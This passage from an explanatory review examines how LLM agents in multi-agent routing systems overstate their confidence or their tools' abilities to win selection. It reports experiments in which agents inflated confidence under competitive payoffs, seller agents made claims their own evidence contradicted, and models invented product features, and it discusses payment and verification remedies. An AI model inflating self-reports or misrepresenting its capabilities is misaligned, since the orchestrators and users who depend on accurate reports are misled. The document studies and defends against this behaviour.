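If every agent overstated its confidence by the same amount, the orchestrator would still choose the same agent, but the amount depends on who owns the agent. A company that runs all the agents in a pool gains nothing when a weaker one displaces a stronger one. A developer who earns a fee for each task gains whenever its own agent is chosen, and can change that agent's prompt or training without notifying the orchestrator. An agent that reports 0.70 when its true chance of success is 0.60 is chosen over a rival that accurately reports 0.65.

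The formula assumes that the chance of selection rises smoothly, as it does when an agent is unsure what its rivals will report. With a known cutoff, the temptation is larger. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, show that an agent at a distance d below the cutoff gains by exaggerating whenever

b > η × d²

where η is the weight of the Brier penalty. With b at 0.4 and η at 1, this covers every agent within 0.63 of the cutoff. Raising η to 40 would deter agents more than 0.1 away, but those closer would still gain. No finite weight removes the problem.

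Concern for its reputation might restrain an agent that expects more work later from overstating its confidence, but it doesn't guarantee honest reports. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses a two-round game in which a user decides whether to delegate each task and learns the result only after delegating. Honest reporting is not an equilibrium in this game, because a user who believed every report would attribute a failure to bad luck, and the agent would lose nothing by bluffing.

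### Exaggeration in experiments

These results concern agents that maximise a payoff. A language model tries to earn a fee only if its prompt or training gives it that goal, so whether models exaggerate their confidence is a separate, empirical question.

Zhou and colleagues tested how agents' reported confidence changed when they were told how selection would be rewarded. Six agents built on Qwen3 and DeepSeek models competed for two places on each of 200 web searches, with their findings fixed in advance. Telling agents they would be rewarded only for being selected raised average confidence by 0.218 compared with a neutral request, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Adding a Brier penalty reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. When a tool showed the agents the expected payoff of every possible report, 75.3% crossed under the Brier penalty. The two tests used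 different prompts, but the pattern suggests that agents better at calculating would exploit a flawed rule more.

In a delegation game, Arghal and colleagues told a model its true chance of success and paid it a fee for each task the user delegated. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. In a second test, the model had to judge its own answers to mathematics questions. Its overconfidence doubled, from 0.096 outside the game to 0.192 within it, and the average gap in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank from 0.285 to 0.139. A recalibration map could remove the added overconfidence but could not restore that gap.

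In both experiments the prompt spelled out the payoff, but *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instructed seller agents only to get selected more often. In simulated markets, these agents wrote descriptions of ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, and buyer agents chose tools from the descriptions. With all five models tested, sellers came to claim data that their tools mostly failed to return. The overstatement stayed mild with four of the models, and buyers did about as well as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average Amazon description made 4.7 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. Buyers' success in that market fell from 89% to about 30%, close to random choice. This is the best evidence that competition alone can lead some models to overstate what they offer, although the sellers were writing advertisements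 rather than reporting confidence scores.

Telling agents to be honest has mixed effects. With one added sentence to that effect, the Gemini sellers exaggerated only mildly. However, *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that models under competitive pressure in simulated shops invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings even when told to be honest.

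Training can also give an agent an incentive to overstate its confidence. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) fine-tuned models on the sales pitches that an audience preferred, and Tang and colleagues cite it as evidence that training to win sales or votes makes models more deceptive. A developer who rewarded an agent for how often orchestrators chose it might unintentionally train it to inflate its confidence.

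Other studies of competing agents are weaker evidence of exaggeration. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) had models bid for simulated work, and their success rates ranged from 18.6% to 92.6%, but they bid on price rather than confidence. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) set the exaggeration himself, so the results show how much harm it can do but not how common it is. When three of ten simulated agents overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45, choosing the agent with the highest claim gave an average quality of 0.55, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random. Choosing the highest claim was worse than random in 10 of 36 variations, mostly those with many dishonest agents and large overstatements.

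### Removing the reward for exaggeration

One remedy is for the orchestrator to deduct exactly the bonus, b, from a selected agent's payment. Then only the Brier score depends on the report, so honest reporting is again the agent's best strategy. Zhou and colleagues tested this with the payoff tool available, and reports differed from the agents' own estimates by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.325 under the Brier penalty alone. But the orchestrator has to know b. When its estimate of b was off by 5%, it made the same selection as under honest reporting in only about 15% of cases. A developer may also gain revenue or publicity that the orchestrator can't see.

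Charging an agent for displacing others makes the scheme sturdier. If the orchestrator selects one agent, the winner receives 1 for a right answer and pays the highest rival report, r. Its expected gain is

q − r

If an agent with a true chance of 0.6 exaggerates to beat a rival that reports 0.7, it loses 0.1 on average. Against a rival that reports 0.5, it wins with an honest report, and a higher one wouldn't change its charge. Zhou and colleagues combine this charge with the refunded bonus and the Brier score. With the same 5% error, their version matched the selection under honest reporting in 46.5% of cases.

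These payments depend on outcomes, including those of agents the orchestrator didn't select. Zhou and colleagues propose checking a random sample and scaling up the payments to compensate. This keeps the incentives the same on average, but checking one answer in ten made the variance of the payments 15 to 30 times higher.

A flat penalty for failure is simpler but less effective. If an agent earns 0.4 for being selected and loses 1 for failing, it gains from selection only when its chance of success exceeds 0.6. This discourages weak agents from competing, but every agent above 0.6 still does best to report a confidence of 1. Yang and colleagues used a related penalty that lowered a seller's reputation, and therefore its sales, when complaints exceeded the usual level. Models invented fewer features once doing so lost them sales and a note after each loss prompted them to reconsider. Stating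 the rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correction in their reasoning. For an agent already in use, the penalty may have no effect unless it reaches the agent's developer.

Some auction designs for routing apply similar ideas to reports other than confidence. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) sets payments so that providers do best by reporting their true costs. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) lets providers estimate their own abilities and proves that they do best by bidding truthfully, given its assumptions about their errors. *Agora* (2026) also calls its selection rule an auction, but the system itself computes each bid from an agent's calibrated confidence and cost.

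An orchestrator can also refuse to act on claims it hasn't checked. Prakash proposes labelling each quality score to show whether it comes from the agent, the system's own records, a third party or a benchmark. Correcting scores against outcomes serves the same purpose, and completely removes any exaggeration that stays constant. But if newcomers start without a correction, a developer whose agent has a poor record can register it again under another name to escape its correction. A cautious starting estimate, or a test before entry, would remove that advantage. For tools, Tang and colleagues suggest that a marketplace show the seller's description alongside its own record of what each tool has returned.
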